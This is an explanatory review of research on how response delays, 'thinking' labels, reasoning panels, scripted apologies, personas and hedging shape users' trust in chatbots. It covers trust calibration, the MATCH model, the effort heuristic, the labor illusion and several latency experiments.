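# How Designed Displays of Deliberation and Emotion Affect Trust in AI Systems

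## What calibrated trust is and which displays can disturb it

People who design chatbots, voice assistants and robots choose how long the user waits for an answer, whether a "thinking" panel appears during the wait, whether the system writes "I'm sorry to hear that", and what name and voice it has. A display is any feature of a system's presentation that suggests deliberation, feeling or character. Displays can change how much people trust a system without changing how accurate its answers are, which is why psychologists and computer scientists study them.

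Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of those tablets, so the user should check with a pharmacist first. In one version, this answer appears at once. In another, the word "Thinking" stays on the screen for nine seconds before the answer appears. A third version opens with "I'm so sorry you're in pain" and then gives the same answer. The medical content is identical in all three versions, so it is equally accurate in each.

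The user can infer very little from the instant answer. A fast model may have just written it, or the service may have stored an earlier reply. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes how operators store and reuse answers to save the cost of generating new ones, and a stored answer is no worse for having arrived quickly.

The nine-second wait is harder to interpret because different causes look the same on screen. The model may have spent the time working through the problem in intermediate text, which can make answers more accurate. But the provider's servers may have been busy, or a designer may have set a timer, and neither gives the user a reason to expect a better answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), for example, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues held back the answers of one large language model (LLM) for 2, 9 or 20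 seconds behind a pulsing cursor.

The sympathy shows at most that the system detected the mention of pain and that its developer wanted it to sound kind. Neither fact is relevant to drug interactions. A wait or a kind word is a warranted cue only if it reflects a real property of the system and designers use it truthfully and in a way that leaves users trusting the system about as much as they should.

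### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual vocabulary for trust in AI comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A user who asks a chatbot for a limerick has almost nothing to lose, so enjoying the limerick doesn't count as trust by this definition.

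Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the answer, taking the tablet, or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions become behavior if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

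Reliability is how often the system is right on a given task. Lee and See speak more broadly of a system's capabilities, but for a chatbot that answers questions, the share of right answers is a reasonable measure of them. Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability, and so rises and falls with it. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Overtrust and distrust both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An example of distrust comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

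Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Suppose three chatbots answer tax questions correctly 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. A user who treats the weakest as if it were right 90% of the time is poorly calibrated. Another user, who feels 75% sure of all three, is perfectly calibrated on average, but this trust doesn't help the user choose among them. It lacks resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how narrowly trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Someone who lets a chatbot summarize a lease but checks every statute it cites has trust with high functional specificity. Someone who trusts it less only for the afternoon when its web search is down has trust with high temporal specificity.

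A friendly voice accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so it can only raise or lower trust in all of them. Raising trust happens to improve calibration when users distrust a good system, but it produces overtrust when the system is poor. A display can help users tell good answers from bad ones only if it varies with the system's chance of being right. Hedges could do this if they appeared mainly on answers that were less likely to be right.

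Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of research on user trust and explainable AI. Lowering trust overall would make people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Users need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on the AI in a particular case. Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust, in the sense of vigilance, as a separate dimension that can coexist with trust, though they concede that researchers have seldom tested this view empirically. They also use "overtrust" for the act of relying wrongly, whereas Lee and See use it for an attitude, so readers comparing studies need to check which meaning is intended.

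### Three families of display

Lee and See divide the evidence that can support trust into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it, and whether that fits the user's interests). Most chatbot users have little evidence about performance because they ask questions whose answers they don't know. They rely on the system's displays instead. Signs of deliberation look like evidence about process, signs of emotion look like evidence about purpose, and a persona can look like evidence about either.

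Signs of deliberation include delays, typing dots, reasoning panels, averted gaze and hedging phrases. Designers draw the typing dots and choose when they appear, although the software may show them only while a request is pending. Engineers likewise script the head movement of a robot that looks away before it speaks, and the running system determines at most when the movement happens. For a reasoning panel, the model generates the reasoning trace, the intermediate text before its answer, while the company decides whether users see that text in full, in summary or not at all. The model also generates hedges such as "probably", but the developers' training and instructions influence how often it does so, and developers can also print a fixed warning under every answer.

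Delay has the most complicated origin. Chen and colleagues list reasoning models, which take longer by design, congestion at the provider, and the operator's choice to stream an answer as the model writes it or show a stored one in a single block. In a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, where visitors compare two anonymous answers, identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often. These votes measure which answer visitors prefer and don't directly measure trust. The cause of the difference is unknown. It may be the effort heuristic, the habit of rating a result higher when more work seems to have gone into it, or streamed text may be easier to read.

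The emotional displays are sympathy, apology and tone of voice. In a scripted system, a person writes each expression of sympathy or apology in advance. A current language model composes these as it runs, and its developers make them more likely through training and instructions. With speech, a designer picks the voice and the speech model sets the pitch and pace of each sentence. Apologies usually follow an error. "You're right, I misread the date" indicates that the system has registered the correction, but the contrite tone gives no reason to think the system will get the next date right.

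A persona is a consistent name, voice, manner or character, often speaking in the first person. The designer settles nearly all of it beforehand, and the system maintains it from one reply to the next. In an experiment with 48 participants, Nass, Moon and colleagues (*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, 1995) found that a minimal set of cues was enough to create a "personality", and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one. Lee and See give an example from later related work, in which software that uses phrases like "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users, and software that uses "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. In such software, "perhaps" looks like a hedge but is part of a character and carries no estimate of certainty, which is one reason users cannot sort displays into families by looking at them.

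### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Tan and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with the sentence "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" on a seven-point scale, and rate thoughtfulness and usefulness separately. Longer waits raised the thoughtfulness ratings but did not detectably change the trust ratings. If the study had measured only thoughtfulness, the result could easily have been misreported as a finding about trust.

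Even questions that contain the word "trust" can be about different things. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asks people how much they trust the system, whether they trust its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. It also measures behavior with a trust game played for money. A participant starts with 100 points and sends some number *x* to the AI. The experimenters triple it, the AI chooses an amount *y* to return, and the participant ends with (100 − *x*) + *y*. The more someone sends, the more they trust the AI to give something back. Unlike a questionnaire, the game gives participants a real stake, but that stake depends on the AI's generosity, so someone who would believe the AI on any chemistry question could still reasonably send it nothing.

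Studies of advice usually record how often people accept the system's answer or change their own to match it. This measures reliance, which depends on more than trust. Lee and See list workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own ability as other factors. In one series of experiments cited by Visser and colleagues, operators left automation switched off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. With the same level of trust in the automation, a novice would therefore rely on it and an expert would not.

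Agreement also rises when people accept more wrong answers, so many researchers measure the accuracy of the final decision. The two measures can diverge. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and users who reject an answer decide alone and are right half the time.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 6 | 15 |
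| Agreement with the system | 70 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 79 | 80 |

Agreement has risen by 20 points and accuracy by one. The users' discrimination, their ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, has mostly gone. They used to accept 30% of the wrong answers and now accept 75%. The loss doesn't show in the accuracy figure because the system is better than its users, so accepting every answer would also score 80%. If the same users, with the same habits, faced harder questions on which the system is right only half the time, they would make 62.5 correct decisions in a hundred without the display and about 55 with it. A display can therefore look harmless, or even mildly helpful, in an experiment with a reliable system and do harm where the system is weak. Reporting the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately avoids the problem, but the experimenter must know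 which answers are right, and in everyday use nobody keeps that record.

### From ELIZA to reasoning models

Displays of feeling are almost as old as conversation with computers. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program of the same name that scans a typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a template and fits the pieces into a stock reply. "I am BLAH" can become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. When a user in the sample conversation types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, the program prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". Weizenbaum cast the program as a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know nothing. If a therapist answers a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking. Users likewise credited ELIZA with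 knowledge and reasoning ability that they had supplied themselves. Weizenbaum added that the program's scripts had so far served largely to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal it. This comes close to asking for calibrated trust.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not as a chatbot. The evidence includes a 1962 article titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent" and an unpublished outline of experiments. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposes degrading ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which people stop believing in it. He never carried out this research.

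In their best-known study, from 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught participants some facts, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The software never called itself "I" and expressed no emotion. Nass and Byron Reeves generalized from such results in *The Media Equation*, arguing that people treat computers and other media as real people and places because the human brain has not evolved fast enough to do otherwise. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes related findings that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favored a computer on their own "team", even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

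The politeness result came from an experiment with only ten people per condition, and it has not been replicated on desktop computers, the kind of machine originally used. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found the same average, 5.7, in both conditions. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the name of Nass's theory.) Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, and expects the response to chatbots to fade too. The replication undermines the claim that the response is automatic and permanent. It is weaker evidence that the response to chatbots will fade, because the desktop program avoided "I" and all emotion, while chatbots use "I" and express emotion often. Heyselaar also notes that participants today may assume all computers are connected,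 and so may have been polite to both. The older experiments are also limited evidence about current systems, since they typically involved a single session with a fixed program, whereas a current chatbot adapts to its user and may remember earlier conversations.

Reasoning models generate a trace before they answer, so a pause can now partly reflect how much computation a model uses on a question. Providers sell this difference by offering "fast" and "thinking" modes. ELIZA's response time, by contrast, depended on its program and on how many other people were using the university's shared computer. Network traffic and design decisions also affect how long a reasoning model takes to respond, and users see only the total wait.

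## Theories of how a display changes trust

A user who sees a chatbot pause for nine seconds has to guess what the pause means. Theories of trust in AI try to explain how people make such guesses and when the guesses mislead them. Some theories describe every step between the system and the user's judgment. Others describe a single psychological mechanism, such as the effort heuristic. Several of these mechanisms may operate at once.

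### The MATCH model

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) distinguish an AI model's trustworthiness from how a system communicates it. Their MATCH model links the two. Its letters stand for the AI model, the system's affordances, the trustworthiness cues these provide, and the heuristics (rules of thumb) users apply to the cues.

Liao and Sundar's account begins with three attributes of the model. They adapt these from performance, process and purpose, the dimensions that Lee and Moray proposed for automation and Lee and See also used. Ability is what the model can do, including how evenly it performs across groups of people and how well it performs on unfamiliar data. Process integrity is whether it reaches its outputs in a way that suits the user's goal. Intention benevolence is whether its makers built it to serve the user, for instance by protecting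 privacy. Users cannot observe any of these attributes directly. Even a published accuracy figure is only a cue, because it estimates from test data how often the model will be right in use.

An affordance is a property that suggests how someone could use a thing. Liao and Sundar list three kinds in AI systems: the generated content, transparency features such as explanations and documentation, and interaction, which ranges from the medium to the customization settings. In these terms, a hedge is part of the generated content, a reasoning panel is a transparency feature, and a delay or a synthetic voice belongs to interaction. They think AI researchers have neglected interaction, although earlier research on websites had shown its importance. In a survey of 2,500 people that they cite, respondents judging a website mentioned its "design look" more often than any other cue.

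In the last step, the user evaluates the content (systematic processing) or applies a rule of thumb triggered by a cue (heuristic processing). One such rule, the "machine heuristic", is that machines are more reliable than people. Another, the "explainability heuristic", is that a system that explains itself must be capable, whatever the explanation contains. People rely on these rules when they lack the ability or motivation to evaluate the content.

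Liao and Sundar illustrate the difference with an imaginary symptom checker and two users, a patient called Eric and a family doctor called Jessie. Both see an explanation listing the symptoms that most influenced the diagnosis. Jessie can check it against her medical knowledge, but Eric, who can't, may take the mere presence of an explanation as proof of the app's skill. Eric also trusts the app more because it is a chatbot with a sleek design, though neither feature affects the quality of its diagnoses. Some shortcuts are reasonable, however. If Eric trusts a diagnosis because doctors have rated the app's diagnoses highly, he is using what Liao and Sundar call a founded heuristic, one that usually holds.

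### Warranted and expensive cues

A trustworthiness cue is warranted, in Liao and Sundar's definition, if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the system's creator uses it without intending to deceive.
- **Relevance:** it reflects the model's ability, its process integrity or the intentions behind it.
- **Calibration:** it leads the intended users to a level of trust that matches the attribute it reflects.

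Because the third condition depends on the audience, the same explanation can be warranted for Jessie and unwarranted for Eric.

Suppose a designer sets a timer that holds back every answer for nine seconds under the word "Thinking". The display fails the truthfulness condition because the designer chose a word that implies the model is still working when it has already finished. Changing the label to "Your answer will appear in nine seconds" would remove the deception, but the delay would still fail the relevance condition, because it would be the same for every answer and for a much worse model. It can't meet the calibration condition either. If users take the wait as a sign of care, they will trust all answers more, good or bad. If the wait leaves their trust unchanged, as the waits in Tan and colleagues' experiment apparently did, it won't affect calibration.

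A designer could make the delay relevant by lengthening it on questions that the model tends to get wrong. Users who took a long wait as a warning would then calibrate their trust better, but those who took it as evidence of hard work would trust the system most when it was least reliable.

A scripted apology is a less clear case. Suppose a chatbot prints "I'm so sorry, I'll be more careful next time" whenever a user reports a mistake. Many users probably read "I'm sorry" as a courtesy, as they would on a broken elevator's sign, so it does not deceive them. The apology would fail the truthfulness condition if the company wanted users to believe that the program felt remorse. "I'll be more careful" is a factual claim, and it is false if nothing in the system changes after the complaint.

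The apology is slightly more relevant than the timer, since it appears only after someone has reported an error. But the script prints the same line whether the error was trivial, dangerous, or not an error at all. A reported error is normally a reason to trust the system a little less, so an apology that fully restores trust usually makes calibration worse, unless someone has also fixed the fault.

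Outsiders will find the truthfulness condition hard to check because it concerns the creator's intent. Liao and Sundar address this problem with theories of costly signaling from evolutionary psychology, which hold that when individuals have a motive to deceive, evolution should favor signals that require resources lower-quality senders lack. Liao and Sundar therefore want companies to favor "expensive" trustworthiness cues, such as comprehensive documentation, certification by an established review board, a good audit record, and customization features. They also call for rules on how companies use cues.

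By this standard, the timer and the apology are poor cues because each takes only a few lines of code, whatever the quality of the model. Genuine reasoning costs the provider money because it takes more computation. That expense would protect users only if the cue they see were also expensive to fake, but they see only the wait, which a timer can imitate for almost nothing.

Liao and Sundar concede that expensive cues could put small companies at a disadvantage. Their definition is also weak because it counts any investment needed to present a cue believably as an expense, and a rich company with a poor model can pay for polished documentation. In signaling theory, cost makes a signal reliable when low-quality senders cannot bear the cost. Certification comes closer to meeting this condition, provided the reviewers would reject a poor model no matter how much its maker spent.

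### Effort and visible work

MATCH does not specify which heuristic a given display will trigger. For pauses and reasoning panels, the obvious candidate is the effort heuristic, which Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues proposed in 2004. In their first experiment, people who were told that a poet had spent 18 hours on a poem rated it higher, and thought it was worth more money, than people who were told 4 hours. In a second experiment with two paintings, participants tended to prefer whichever one they believed had taken 26 hours instead of 4, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. In a third, the supposed hours of work influenced ratings of medieval armor more when the picture was blurry, which suggests that people rely more on effort when quality is hard to see.

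In 2023 Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments, and FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The painting result replicated, but the poem result failed in one sample and was inconclusive in a revised second attempt. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, had already found that the inference depends on what people believe about the product. Their participants inferred quality from effort when they thought of good art as a matter of effort, but not when they thought of it as a matter of talent.

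Judging quality by effort is often a sensible rule of thumb. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) points out that prolonged work usually improves paintings and books. The inference is less reliable with AI because, as *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026) notes, generative AI makes effort harder to infer from the output alone. A user who cares about effort therefore has to look for it elsewhere, perhaps in the pause before a response or the panel that displays the system's reasoning.

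People attribute effort to machines. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants thought AI-written expressions of empathy had taken more effort than human ones. The more effort they attributed to one source relative to the other, the higher they rated its replies and the more often they chose it. This is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, so participants may have inferred the effort from the quality of the replies.

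The effort heuristic, applied to chatbots, predicts that users will rate an answer higher after a longer wait if they believe the system spent the time working. The effect should be largest when users can't judge the answer themselves, and it should disappear if they blame the wait on a busy server.

The labor illusion is a related idea with a different prediction about silent waits. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built a mock travel website and had 266 people search it for the same trip. Some got results instantly. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites supposedly being searched. Everyone got the same results. People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 among those who saw only the bar.

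In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one and then chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it.

Buell and Norton think the preference comes from gratitude, because customers who see the work feel that the service has exerted itself for them and value it more in return. The third experiment provides evidence against a simpler explanation, that customers merely learn how much work the site does. Some participants saw a list of roughly 100 sites and then waited 30 seconds while watching a plain progress bar. They estimated that the service had searched 53 sites, nearly twice the estimate of those who watched the search unfold, yet they valued it less (4.49 against 5.13). The evidence for gratitude is weaker, since it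 consists of correlations among answers that the same people gave in one survey.

The illusion reversed when the results were bad. On a mock dating website, participants who watched a 15-second search before seeing a "perfect match" with an unattractive photograph rated the service 2.47, while those who got the same match instantly rated it 3.24.

These are ratings of value, and Buell and Norton did not test whether anyone would depend on the results. If the mechanism also applies to trust, a bare pause should lower trust, a pause with visible steps should raise it, and the steps should backfire when the user can see that the answer is poor. That backfire would give little protection to someone asking about ibuprofen and blood pressure, because a wrong answer about a drug is much harder to recognize than an unattractive photograph.

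Showing work can also improve the work. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes experiments in food service in which customers and employees could see each other. Customers reported 22.2% higher quality, and throughput times fell by 19.2%. Employees who could see the customers felt their work was more appreciated. A reasoning panel cannot improve an answer the model has already produced, so any gain in trust from the panel alone must come from its effect on the user.

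### Mind, feeling and ease

A display may also lead users to anthropomorphize the system by attributing a mind to it. People who pause before a difficult answer are often thinking, and users may interpret a machine's pause the same way. If so, signs of deliberation should raise belief in the system's reasoning, and the pause should have less effect on users who learn that a timer caused it. Signs of emotion should raise belief that the system cares, but not that it is better at tasks such as arithmetic. In older experiments on computers as social actors, however, people treated computers socially while denying that computers deserved it. A humanlike display might therefore affect people who don't believe the machine has a mind, and a questionnaire about such beliefs would miss the effect.

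Emotional displays may work through a different kind of trust. Cognitive trust rests on reasons to think someone is competent and dependable, while affective trust rests on feelings, such as the sense that the other person or system cares. A sympathetic chatbot conveys more warmth, or friendly intent, which should mainly increase affective trust. A user may feel more comfortable describing an embarrassing symptom to it without being more inclined to believe what it writes about drugs.

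The two kinds of trust may not stay separate, though. Liao and Sundar note that transparency features often raise trust even in models that people shouldn't rely on. They suggest that these features may increase trust in the makers' intentions or in the process rather than in the model's ability. Sympathy could have a similar effect. If a study asked only whether people trust the system, their answers would combine all of these kinds of trust, so the study couldn't show whether warmth had made the drug advice more believable.

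The remaining mechanism is ease of processing. People judge things partly by how easy they are to read, see or remember. For example, people like a picture better when it is clear than when it is blurry. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review how this ease affects judgments, including those of trust, risk and truth. The theory predicts that a short, plain answer will seem more credible than a tangled one with the same content. It also predicts that hedges will lower trust if they make sentences harder to follow, even when readers ignore the doubt the hedges express.

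The effort heuristic is about the producer's work and ease of processing is about the reader's, so both can be true. But they predict different reactions to a long reasoning trace. A user who judges by effort should be more impressed by three thousand words of visible reasoning than by three hundred, while one who judges by ease should prefer the shorter trace and might trust the answer most if the reasoning panel stayed closed. An experiment that varied the trace's length and readability separately could show which tendency is stronger. Another could compare two identical pauses, one labeled "thinking" and the other "server busy". The effort heuristic and attribution of mind both predict higher trust after the "thinking" label, while ease of processing gives no reason to expect a difference.

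### Cue validity and cue use

None of these mechanisms requires the answer to be any better, so whether a display misleads people depends on how closely it follows the system's real quality and how much weight people give it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) make this the center of their trustworthiness assessment model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. The model draws on psychological research into how people judge one another. We can't see a stranger's extraversion, so we infer it from cues such as colorful clothes and talkativeness. Users likewise can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they form a perception of it from cues. Schlicker and colleagues include the time a system takes to produce an output among the possible cues.

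In their model, the accuracy of the result depends on four things. The system's cue must be relevant, meaning that it correlates with actual trustworthiness, and it must be available. The user must detect the cue and utilize it properly, by interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight. Visser and colleagues summarize an earlier version of the model in two factors, the validity of the cues and how people apply them.

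Validity and use combine by multiplication. Suppose a chatbot hedges more on answers that are likely to be wrong, so that the absence of hedging correlates 0.6 with correctness (its validity), and the user's confidence correlates 0.5 with the absence of hedging (its use). If nothing else connects confidence to correctness, confidence will correlate 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with correctness. A pause unrelated to correctness has a validity of zero, so the product is zero however closely the user attends to it.

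Useless cues can also dilute useful ones. A user who judged by hedging alone would reach a correlation of 0.6. Suppose instead that the user gives equal weight to hedging and to the length of a pause that varies at random with network traffic. If the two cues are equally variable and unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42. A pause of constant length would not lower the correlation, because it could only shift the user's confidence in every answer by the same amount.

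Schlicker and colleagues give anthropomorphism as their example of a cue that people weight heavily although it may not be valid. Designers can make any system humanlike, whatever its capabilities. Schlicker and colleagues also describe research in which people gave more weight to a few personal experiences than to large-scale tests, and more weight to early errors than to later ones. Someone who encounters an error on the first day may therefore trust a good system too little for some time. An apology could then happen to improve calibration by restoring the lost trust.

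The model also distinguishes accurate judgments from justified ones. A user who reasons well from every available cue can still be wrong if the relevant cue is missing. Users who trust a chatbot too much because of a fake "Thinking" label may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what the designer showed them, though the chatbot's owner might blame them. They may also pass that conclusion on to others. If an employee tells a coworker that the chatbot "really thinks things through", the coworker has received what Schlicker and colleagues call a secondary cue, and may trust the system without having seen the label.

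In this model, actual trustworthiness depends on a person's standards for a particular task. A diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert may reasonably demand 95%. The same rise in trust could therefore be appropriate for the novice but not for the expert.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A display can change users' decisions by making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or by making them more willing to accept answers in general. Suppose that without any display a user accepts 70% of a chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that a "Thinking" animation raises both rates by 15 points, to 85% and 55%. The gap is still 30 points, so by this simple measure the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

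A decision is good if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If the chatbot is right 80 times in 100, the user without the display accepts 56 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, for a total of 68 good decisions. With the display, the user accepts 68 right answers and rejects 9 wrong ones, for a total of 77. If the chatbot is right only 40 times in 100, the same change in behavior reduces good decisions from 64 to 61. When the display raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, it helps if the chatbot is right more than half the time and does harm if it is right less often than that.

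That rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true of medical advice. A patient who rejects a right answer about ibuprofen may waste a trip to the pharmacist, while one who accepts a wrong answer may end up ill. If rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does 5, then at 80% reliability the user without the display rejects 24 right answers and accepts 8 wrong ones, for a total harm of 24 + (8 × 5) = 64. With the display, the user rejects 12 right answers and accepts 11 wrong ones, for a total of 12 + (11 × 5) = 67. The display slightly increases total harm even though it produces nine more good decisions. With these weights, a general rise in acceptance reduces harm only if the system is right more than five times in six, or about 83% of the time.

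The table also includes a different display, such as well-placed hedging, that raises acceptance of right answers to 80% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 30%.

| | No display | "Thinking" animation | Well-placed hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| Good decisions in 100, system right 80 times | 68 | 77 | 78 |
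| Good decisions in 100, system right 40 times | 64 | 61 | 74 |
| Total cost, system right 80 times | 64 | 67 | 46 |
| Total cost, system right 40 times | 132 | 171 | 98 |

The hedging helps in every row because it improves discrimination. In an experiment that used only the more reliable system and counted only good decisions, the two displays would look almost equal, at 77 and 78.

Higher trust alone does not prove overtrust. With the 80% system, the user accepted 64 answers in 100 before the animation and 79 after it, so the animation brought acceptance closer to the 80 that were right. With the 40% system, acceptance rose from 52 to 67, further above the 40 that were right. Acceptance measures reliance, but the same reasoning applies to ratings of trust. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend testing a cue on models of different quality to see whether people's trust changes with that quality.

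## Experiments on pauses, filler words and hedging

A silent pause is the easiest sign of deliberation to study, because a programmer can lengthen it without changing a word of the answer. The effort heuristic and the labor illusion lead to different predictions about whether a wait makes the answer seem better when the user sees no work being done. Fillers and hedges, by contrast, add information to the answer, because someone who hears "um" or reads "I'm not sure" has a reason to think it may be wrong.

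### A delay before the first word

Tan and colleagues tested silent pauses on 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. All of them used GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling a gap in an article. The others did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist. The software sent each prompt to the model immediately but showed the first word of the reply only after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then displayed the rest at the same speed for everyone. The screen had no "thinking" label, so participants had to interpret the wait themselves.

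Each participant had the same delay across three tasks and then rated the answers on seven-point scales. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after 2-second delays, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The increase from 2 seconds was statistically significant for both longer delays, but 20 seconds brought no reliable gain over 9. Answers were also rated more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), and no other difference in usefulness was reliable.

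Trust in the information did not change significantly, with averages between 5.80 and 6.19 across conditions. This is weak evidence that delay does not affect trust, because the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Tan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, and the effect they found on thoughtfulness was somewhat smaller than that. Ratings were also near the top of the scale, with little room to rise, and participants had little to lose if a slogan for a fictional company turned out badly.

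The delay didn't detectably change behavior either. People sent about as many prompts and copied text about as often whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. Copying is at best a rough measure of reliance, and the tasks had no answer key, so the experiment could not show whether a pause makes people accept more wrong answers.

NYU Tandon's own account of the experiment, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, reports the gains in thoughtfulness and usefulness but leaves out that trust ratings stayed flat. It also warns that people "may place undue trust in slower systems", so a reader could easily conclude that the delay had raised trust. The warning is a reasonable hypothesis, but this experiment doesn't support it.

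Tan and colleagues asked participants afterwards about delays, and 140 of the 240 said they had noticed one. When these 140 people described its influence in their own words, about 45% wrote that it had made little or no difference, about 31% (43 people) interpreted it as the system "thinking" or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet had cut off.

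Those 43 people make up only 18% of the whole sample. The real share may be higher, because someone who interprets a pause as thinking may not call it a delay. It may be lower, because the question listed thoughtfulness among the qualities participants might comment on.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to reward slow answers less. In the French chatbot arena, busy servers sometimes delayed answers for reasons unrelated to their content, and Chen and colleagues used these delays to estimate how waiting affects votes. Doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. It did lower the chance that a visitor asked a second question, by about 1.3 points from a base of 23%.

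These results are compatible with the laboratory ones, since Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, while congestion increased the total time to the last word. But the arena results don't suggest that slower answers would win users over.

### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reported seven studies with 1,928 participants, which found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly, but not a human's. In a typical study, participants imagined that they were sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. They read that the prediction had come "immediately" or "after a long pause", without experiencing the wait themselves, and then rated how accurate they thought it was.

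The third study, with 486 people, gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Source of the prediction | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness helped the colleague far more than it hurt the algorithm. The question's wording may have increased both effects, because it reminded participants of the response time just before they answered. Other studies in the set used neutral questions and still found that slow algorithms did worse.

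A later study suggests that the effect occurs because slow predictions reduce trust, not because quick ones increase it. People were more inclined to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague after a slow prediction (3.90 out of 7) than after a quick one (3.48). A separate group that knew nothing about the timing averaged 3.54, almost the same as after a quick prediction.

The best evidence on reliance comes from the final study, in which 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 real football matches. Each prediction had a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, which the researchers had assigned at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy. Participants then chose three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Quick predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, compared with the half or so expected if speed made no difference. Americans, who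 knew less about the English league, favored quick predictions more strongly than British participants did (67.6% against 59.3%). People apparently rely more on speed when they have less other information to judge by, and most people who ask a chatbot about medicine are in that position.

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which slowness had a third kind of effect. A slower response helped people judge how accurate the algorithm was, which is different from making them think it was more accurate. This should raise their opinion of a good algorithm and lower their opinion of a bad one, so a study that averaged over both might have detected no change in trust.

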